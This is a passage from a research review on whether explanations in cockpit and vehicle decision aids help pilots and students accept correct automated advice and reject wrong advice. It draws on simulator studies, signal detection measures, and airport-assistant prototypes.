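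Only three pilots asked why the app had recommended a particular airport. Seventeen asked what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. A designer could answer the questions about figures in the column headings, without explaining how the ranking works.

The earlier interviews, with eight pilots who averaged over 10,000 flying hours, were more favourable to recommendations. The researchers demonstrated two mock-ups over video calls. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other only gave hints, including in normal flight. Five pilots preferred the ranking and two preferred the hints, while five said they would like a combination. However, the ranking mock-up was also less cluttered, and four pilots saw little difference between the two beyond the layout, so these preferences are limited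 evidence about the two ideas.

Zhang and colleagues found a tension in what these pilots said about trust. Seven of the eight insisted on being able to rely on the system, and they did not want to wonder whether it was correct in the middle of a decision. When the researchers asked about a no-fly zone that the system did not know about, one pilot said he wouldn't use the system in that case: "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would decide first and consult it afterwards.

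The researchers explain this by saying that pilots want to fit the tool into their own thinking and don't want checking it to become their main task. This is plausible, but the pilots may also have described how they should behave rather than how they do. In the 2024 study, pilots who were given only recommendations visibly used them to confirm a decision they had already made in four of 24 cases. They may have done so at other times without saying it, but the result still suggests that deciding first is harder in an emergency than it sounds in an interview.

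### A helicopter route, or all the safe routes

A Delft experiment compared a recommendation with a display of the available choices more directly. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight helicopter pilots fly a simulator between waypoints while avoiding storms on a limited amount of fuel. Five had private licences and three had commercial or more advanced ones. They used three displays:

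- A plain map of the storms and waypoints, with the direct route.
- An advisory display, which added one recommended route around the storms.
- A constraint-based display, which added a shaded area containing every safe turning point, with ellipses showing how many extra kilometres each would cost.

The software behind the advisory and constraint-based displays considered only routes with a single turn. The researchers created two situations it could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two storms and needed two turns. In the other, a new storm appeared on the map but the software did not account for it, so the recommended route went through the storm. Every pilot faced both situations with each display, making 16 cases per display.

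Pilots chose the best route in 14 of 16 cases with each of the plain map and the constraint-based display, but in only six of 16 with the advisory display, which recommended a route. All eight pilots found the gap with the plain map, seven found it with the constraint-based display, and two found it with the advisory display (p < 0.01).

When the new storm appeared, nobody followed the recommended route into it. But four of the eight pilots still passed the storms on the side the route had suggested, even though that was now the longer way round. An acceptance log would record four rejections and not show the influence of the advice. The difference between displays here (p = 0.018) just missed the significance threshold of 0.01, which the researchers had made stricter because they ran several tests.

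The pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, even in the runs where its route crossed a storm. They found the constraint-based display hard to learn and laborious to use. They also made no better decisions with it than with the plain map, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a bare recommendation than for showing pilots extra information.

The study also doesn't show what effect an explanation would have had, because the recommended route had none. A line such as "best route with one turn" might have prompted pilots to look for a route with two turns. The pilots were also flying by hand, which leaves less attention for questioning a route than an airline crew has with the autopilot on.

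### Two German airport assistants

Besides IPAS, the German Aerospace Center has developed airport assistants such as the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant, a tablet app that recommends three airports throughout the flight. The app makes recommendations even in cruise, whereas the hints version in the 2024 study gave pilots only evidence during that phase. Niermann and colleagues want crews to compare the app's choices with their own while they have time to think.

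Pilots can replace the third airport with one they choose and ask why the app prefers the others. This lets them start from their own choice and use the explanation to challenge it. A comparison mode greys out the factors on which the three airports are equal and moves them to the bottom of the table. Pilots can also check the source and age of the data.

Niermann and colleagues expect trust to grow when the app's suggestions match what crews already have in mind. Pilots particularly liked airports within about 30 degrees of the direction of flight, and the app prioritizes airports ahead, partly because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decide. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to overlook good options behind them. A captain who has seen the app's suggestions match their own choices on many routine flights has therefore learned little about how well it will perform when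 the best airport is behind the aircraft.

Eighteen airline pilots evaluated the interface in several workshops but reached no clear view on how much of the screen the map should fill. The paper claims that simulations and preliminary evaluations show a significant reduction in pilots' cognitive load, but gives no measurements to support this. It does not report whether pilots accepted the app's advice or made better decisions with it.

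*Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz) reports on 14 pilots who looked for an alternate airport in two online exercises. Those who gave their details averaged 15,600 flying hours. In one exercise, a jammed rudder limited the crosswind they could accept to 15 knots. In the other, they lost a hydraulic system over the North Sea and could not retract the landing gear once it was down. The prototype let them filter airports by criteria such as crosswind and spare runway length, and ranked the results by five equally weighted factors.

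The pilots rated most features favourably, and 11 of the 14 approved of the prototype's support in the hydraulic failure. The ratings did not differ significantly by age, experience or rank. But 13 said the filter for their airline's airports did not cover what the airline would need, and they suggested adding factors such as maintenance and ground handling.

The pilots liked the comparison view least, although pilots in other studies had asked for a way to compare airports. Its bars showed how much better or worse each airport was than a chosen one, scaled to the largest value in each column. If two airports are 20 and 40 miles further away than the chosen one and a third is 400 miles further, the first two get bars at 5% and 10% of full height, which are hard to tell apart. Without the third airport, they would be at 50% and 100%. One pilot asked for a way to exclude airports for this reason,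 and most said the view took practice to read.

Paul and colleagues did not measure acceptance or the quality of the pilots' choices. The pilots could not operate the prototype themselves, and neither malfunction required an immediate landing. The pilots' ratings therefore can't show whether a crew in a hurry would work through the filters and bars or go straight to the top-ranked option.

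## When the advice is wrong: does more explanation help operators reject it?

Most of the pilots and controllers in the experiments so far received advice that was sound, or at least workable, so their acceptance rates can't show how well they would have caught wrong advice. Ho and colleagues did, however, suspect some over-trust among NASA's pilots.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia deliberately made some of the advice wrong in experiments, mostly with students, published from 2023 to 2025. Fuller explanations generally led the students to accept more correct advice, but not to reject more wrong advice.

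### Telling good advice from bad, and leaning towards yes

An operator who starts accepting more advice may have become better at recognising good advice, or may have become more inclined to accept any advice. Signal detection theory separates the two. In this model, the operator forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is and accepts it if that impression is above a threshold. Right advice usually, but not always, seems sounder than wrong advice.

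The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions of right and wrong advice. An operator with a d′ of 0 can't tell right advice from wrong. The threshold's position, c, is 0 when it lies midway between the two averages, negative when the operator leans towards accepting advice, and positive when the operator leans towards rejecting it.

Researchers calculate both from H, the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and F, the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts:

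d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose an airline replaces an aid's display with one that explains more (the figures are invented):

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 40% | 60% |
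| d′ | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.77 |
| Correct decisions if 90% of the advice is right | 78% | 85% |

With the old display, z(H) is 0.842 and z(F) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of 1.10 and a c of −0.29. With the new one, operators are slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong and much more inclined to agree. They still make more correct decisions, because accepting is the correct response nine times in ten. The new display would lead to more correct decisions than the old one with any aid that is right more than two-thirds of the time.

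But the percentage of correct decisions counts every mistake equally. Over 1,000 recommendations, the new display prevents 90 rejections of correct advice and adds 20 acceptances of wrong advice. The new display is better only if accepting wrong advice is less than 4.5 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. If wrong advice could put an aircraft in danger, the airline should keep the old display.

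A negative c can be appropriate. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice were equally bad, an operator with a d′ of 1.1 and an aid that is right 90% of the time would do best with a c of about −2, and would accept more than 90% of the wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as bad, the best c is 0. If it is a hundred times as bad, the operator should accept only about one right recommendation in 20, which makes the aid nearly useless. Where errors are catastrophic, an explanation is valuable mainly if it raises d′, especially by helping operators catch wrong advice.

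### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

In the Western Australian experiments, each mission offered a choice of two uncrewed vehicles, which could travel by air, land or water. Participants compared them on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Each factor had a weight, such as 45%, 45% and 10%, and conditions along the route, such as rain or traffic, could change the values. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and participants either accepted it or chose the other, Plan B. A map showed all the conditions and values, so participants could work out the correct choice without the aid.

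When the Recommender was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. The basic display showed only how it weighted the three qualities, which is close to advice with no explanation. The fuller display, a detailed justification, showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each quality, with bar graphs of its calculations and a symbol for every condition it had included. If it had left out the rain, the graph had no rain symbol, and a participant could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

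On some missions, the Recommender made a mistake too small to change the answer. Participants therefore had to judge whether an error mattered, rather than reject the advice whenever they found one.

### More right advice accepted, but no more wrong advice rejected

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 200 missions each, half with the basic display and half with the fuller one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the right advice, decided about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender slightly more. But they rejected almost the same share of the wrong advice, 73% compared with 72% with the basic display.

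The table shows this experiment alongside others that compared a lesser with a fuller explanation:

| Experiment | Participants | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | 193 | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds |
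| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 73 | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 88 | Rose | No significant change | Fell |

In the 2024 experiment, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and c fell from −0.25 to −0.39. The paper describes this as more accurate use of the aid together with a greater bias towards agreeing. Both figures largely reflect the same change, which is that the students accepted more right advice but no more wrong advice than before. When acceptance of right advice rises and acceptance of wrong advice stays the same, the formulas automatically give a higher d′ and a lower c.

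The students did miss a possible benefit, though. According to the model, if d′ had risen as it did and c had stayed at −0.25, their acceptance of wrong advice would have fallen from about 26% to 21%. With the shift in c, it falls only to about 25%. (These figures differ a little from the observed rates because they are calculated from averages across students.) In effect, the students' better discrimination led them to accept more right advice but hardly any less wrong advice.

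The 2023 experiment tested whether this depends on how reliable the aid is. Gegoff and colleagues gave some participants an aid that was reliable on 65% of missions and others one that was reliable on 90%. They called a mission reliable only if the aid's information and recommendation were both right, and counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant had also correctly judged the accuracy of the information. Even the less detailed display showed the final scores, and the more detailed one also showed how the aid had arrived at them.

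With the less detailed display, participants accepted correct advice less often from the 65% accurate aid than from the 90% accurate aid. With the more detailed display, this difference disappeared. The explanation reduced underuse of the aid by letting participants see that a particular recommendation was sound even though the aid was often wrong.

The fuller display did not protect participants from overreliance on the better aid. With that display, they rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the aid that was right 65% of the time, but only 65% of the wrong advice from the aid that was right 90% of the time. With the lesser display, they rejected 67% of the wrong advice from the more reliable aid. This is the more worrying part of the result for aviation, because an aid approved for a cockpit would presumably be right far more than 90% of the time. However, the display did not significantly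 change the effect of reliability on rejection (p = 0.12), so the 11-point drop is only suggestive.

### A confidence rating moved the threshold

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw each recommendation rated as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that the Recommender was right 90% of the time with the first rating and 60% with the second, which was true. A confidence rating is a brief summary, much like the 90% for Norwood.

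Students who saw the aid's confidence ratings did no better overall than those who didn't. They clearly used the ratings, because they accepted 91% of the right advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. But they also rejected less of the wrong advice when the aid was highly confident, 64% compared with 74%. The rating changed how readily students accepted advice (c) but had no significant effect on how well they told right advice from wrong (d′), and the fuller explanation did not alter this.

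The students had good reason to lean towards accepting a recommendation when the aid reported high confidence. In each block of 100 missions, only five of the 25 wrong recommendations were labelled highly confident, so most of the wrong advice they accepted was labelled "somewhat confident". The danger, as with NASA's risk number, is that an aid can report high confidence because it lacks a fact.

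An earlier experiment with pilots was more encouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues describe how McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots advice about in-flight icing, with a confidence level that changed from case to case. These pilots followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But the aid was right in only 25% of low-confidence cases, so pilots could do well in those cases by always doing the opposite, as some reported doing. If the aid were right in 60% of such cases, a student who always did the opposite would be wrong more often than right.

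### Extra information without a recommendation

Zhang and colleagues found that pilots given a recommendation were more likely to overlook the traffic at Hanover than pilots given a plain table. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 142 students, that tested the idea behind their objection, that people examine information more closely when no one has told them the answer. Each student received either no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

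After each mission, students with extra information had to say whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) and supports the idea that recommendations reduce scrutiny, but it was only about one mission in 100.

The students also chose the correct vehicle more often with recommendations (89% of the time, compared with 85% without them) and decided about a second faster. The aid itself was right only 82.5% of the time, so to do better than it did, they must have rejected a good deal of its wrong advice.

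Extra information significantly improved the students' choices when they also had a recommendation, but not when they didn't. Gegoff and colleagues suggest, based on this, that providing both may be best. The evidence for that is weak, because the benefit of the information did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.28). The experiment is evidence against the opposite prediction, that information helps more when there is no recommendation.

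This is consistent with what happened with Hanover. The students could find every relevant fact on the map, and the aid had used some of those facts wrongly, whereas the pilots had to think of a fact that wasn't on the screen. A recommendation might barely affect how well people check the data in front of them and still discourage them from thinking beyond it.

### Letting operators choose the detail

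Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) hoped that students would read an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. In two experiments, each student completed 50 missions with the basic display, 50 with the fuller one, and 50 in which they could choose between the two. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. Students could open the fuller display without penalty or delay.

Students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve of 73 students in the first and 21 of 88 in the second never chose it. Having the choice did not make students better at telling right advice from wrong than either fixed display did. With the choice, they accepted more right advice than with the basic display, but they did not reject significantly more wrong advice. They also accepted more right advice when they always had the fuller display than when they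 had the basic one.

In the first experiment, students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before choosing a display. Their ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for missions where they chose the fuller display and 3.9 for the others. The stakes made no significant difference to their choice. Students knew they would lose more of their bonus for a mistake on a high-risk mission, but they chose the fuller display on 40% of those missions and 37% of the low-risk ones.

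People who ask for detail only when a choice seems hard may not ask when they need it, because the advice can be wrong even when a mission looks easy. In the first experiment, students also had to choose the display before they saw the recommendation, so they couldn't ask for detail in response to advice that looked odd. In the second, they could open the detail at any time during a mission, but did so only slightly more often.

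These results are a warning about displays such as IPAS, which leave it to pilots to open the detail. But students who opened the detail may still have gained something from it. They tended to open it on harder missions, so their results on those missions can't fairly be compared with their results on the rest.

The experiments were also a weak test of choice, because the fuller display did not significantly improve d′ overall in either experiment. In the first, students accepted more correct advice with the fuller display, but c fell from −0.30 to −0.48 and d′ did not significantly change, which looks more like the display persuaded them than helped them check the advice. In the second, d′ was higher with the fuller display among students who used it in the final block of missions, but not among those who used it in the first block. Students may have needed practice before they could use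 the explanation well.

To resolve the conflict with their earlier findings, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments on fixed displays, including these two. On average, the fuller display raised d′, shortened decisions, reduced workload, increased trust and made participants more inclined to agree with the advice. d′ improved because participants accepted more of the correct advice. Their rejection of wrong advice did not reliably change. The six experiments used nearly the same task, so the pooled result is good evidence about that task but weaker evidence about others.

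### Reviews and experiments elsewhere

Broader surveys of the research are more favourable to explanation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) write that a 2022 systematic review by Van de Merwe and colleagues found transparency generally helpful to people working with automation. They also describe a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on automation. Pharmer and colleagues call the accuracy benefit large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion.

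An improvement in average accuracy is consistent with the Western Australian results, because people can become more accurate by accepting correct advice more often. The meta-analysis also examined cases where automation failed, but the summary gives no separate figure for them, so the average can't show whether explanations helped people catch errors.

In some experiments, more explanation did not help even on average. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that with more transparency, people managing uncrewed vehicles became worse at telling right advice from wrong and rejected less of the wrong advice. In a 2026 study of drone security, agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.86 and 0.89, but decisions did not improve.

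Pharmer and colleagues tested explanations on a simulated ship. An aid named Caskade advised students whether to turn left or right to avoid another vessel. In the second of two experiments, half of the 56 students also saw how confident Caskade was. Its turn advice was wrong eight times out of 32.

The confidence figure had no significant effect on trust, safety or acceptance. Students who saw it accepted 76.2% of the correct turn advice, compared with 74.5% for those who didn't. They also accepted more of the wrong advice (60.6%, compared with 51.3%), which is worse for safety, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

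The confidence figure may not have been informative enough to help. Caskade's turn advice was always right on the easiest problems, where it showed 75% to 80% confidence. On the hardest problems, it was wrong 41% of the time but still showed 65% to 69%. A student who took these numbers at face value would have trusted the advice too little on easy problems and too much on hard ones.

It is also unclear how harmful the wrong advice was. Pharmer and colleagues judged Caskade's recommendations on a combination of safety, efficiency and the rules for passing other ships. When students rejected its wrong advice, they passed about 21 pixels from the other vessel on average, compared with 56 to 58 when they accepted it. By these figures, many rejections that count as correct led to closer passes.

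In the other experiment, with 72 students, the researchers explained before the task that Caskade took the passing rules into account, including the general rule to turn right and pass behind. When Caskade correctly advised a left turn, which went against that rule, students accepted the advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They accepted wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

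Students accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which is what a designer would want. But this result comes from comparing two separate studies, and the researchers had also changed how Caskade worked. Students may have responded to better advice and not to the explanation. A briefing before a flight would be worth testing properly, because it takes no time during an emergency.

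### Can people see the error in the explanation?

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice only if it gives them some sign that the advice is wrong. A confidence rating can only prompt people to look for a mistake, not identify it, and the rating may be high if the aid hasn't detected the mistake. NASA's stated reasons were similarly limited when a passenger fell ill, because they left out hospitals.

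The fuller display in Western Australia did contain the evidence, so it is more surprising that students caught no more errors with it. They may already have been catching errors with the basic display, which required them to do the calculation themselves. Anyone who did it correctly would notice when Plan A was wrong. With the fuller display, they could look over the Recommender's calculation instead, which would be faster but might catch only about as many errors.

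The mistakes may also have been hard to spot. When the Recommender failed to account for rain, students had to notice that a symbol was missing. A line reading "Rain on this route: not included" would have made the error much easier to see, but an aid can show that line only if it has data on the rain. In a cockpit, the time of the weather report is a more practical cue, because the aid can show it without detecting an error.

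The experiments didn't record what the students looked at, so they can't confirm either account. Gegoff and colleagues say the same about their own results, and suggest tracking participants' eye movements or having them uncover each piece of information to read it.

### Time pressure and other tasks

Students in these experiments had up to 25, 30 or 60 seconds to make each decision and usually needed less than 20. They had no other tasks. Under those conditions, the graphs saved them mental arithmetic, which probably explains why they decided faster and reported less workload.

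Pilots with several tasks had the opposite experience in a US Army experiment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 aviators, averaging about 2,600 flying hours, do four tasks at once on a simple simulator. They tracked a target, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel. Automation could take over some of this work when the load became too high. On half the runs, a display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions.

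That display increased the pilots' workload (p = 0.002) and did not significantly increase their trust (p = 0.098). They also understood the situation less well with it and were less able to anticipate what would happen next. The pilots were already watching four tasks, and the explanation gave them one more thing to read. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information only in particular phases of flight or on request.

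This experiment did not test whether explanations help pilots reject wrong advice. The automation took over tasks, by itself or with the pilot's consent, rather than recommending actions that could be right or wrong. The experiment mainly shows that the reduction in workload among students may not carry over to a busy cockpit.

The Western Australian group has tested time pressure and additional tasks in other experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency did not offset the accuracy lost to either. The explanation may still have been useful under pressure. If a second task lowers accuracy by five points with both displays, operators can still be more accurate with the fuller display, even though it does not reduce the loss.

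### From students to crews

The students had a training presentation and 20 practice missions without the aid, and could earn at most about 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Professional crews know far more about their task and have much more to lose. A captain may reject a recommendation because the airport usually fills up in bad weather, but students could not have this kind of knowledge about an invented mission. Experience can also lead people to reject correct advice, as controllers did when it differed from their own way of working.

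Tatasciore and colleagues argue that the benefits probably extend to experts, because studies with experts in more realistic settings have generally found better performance with transparency. One of the four studies they cite is the NASA simulation by Sadler and colleagues, which tested pilots, although they label it a study of soldiers. It gives little support to the claim because it didn't independently measure whether the pilots' decisions were good.

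After each mission, the software also showed the students whether the Recommender had been right, which is feedback crews rarely get. Over a hundred or more missions, the students could learn how often it failed and what its failures looked like. An airline crew that accepts a diversion to Norwood and lands safely will probably never find out whether Westbury would have been better.

The size of the effects, such as the five-point rise in students' acceptance of right advice, therefore shouldn't be applied to aviation crews. The general pattern seems more likely to hold, because it doesn't depend on inexperience. An explanation makes right advice easier to confirm, and people who find that an aid is usually right have less reason to search its reasoning for a mistake. Professional crews might search harder because the stakes are higher, but so far there is little direct evidence that they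 do.

Such evidence is hard to collect because good aids are seldom wrong. Each student in the 2024 experiment saw 50 wrong recommendations. If an aid is right 98% of the time, a pilot would need about 2,500 recommendations to see 50 wrong ones, but each pilot in the 2016 NASA simulation handled only 36. Experimenters can make the aid wrong more often, but pilots may then become more suspicious than they would be in an airliner and catch errors that a crew used to good advice would miss.
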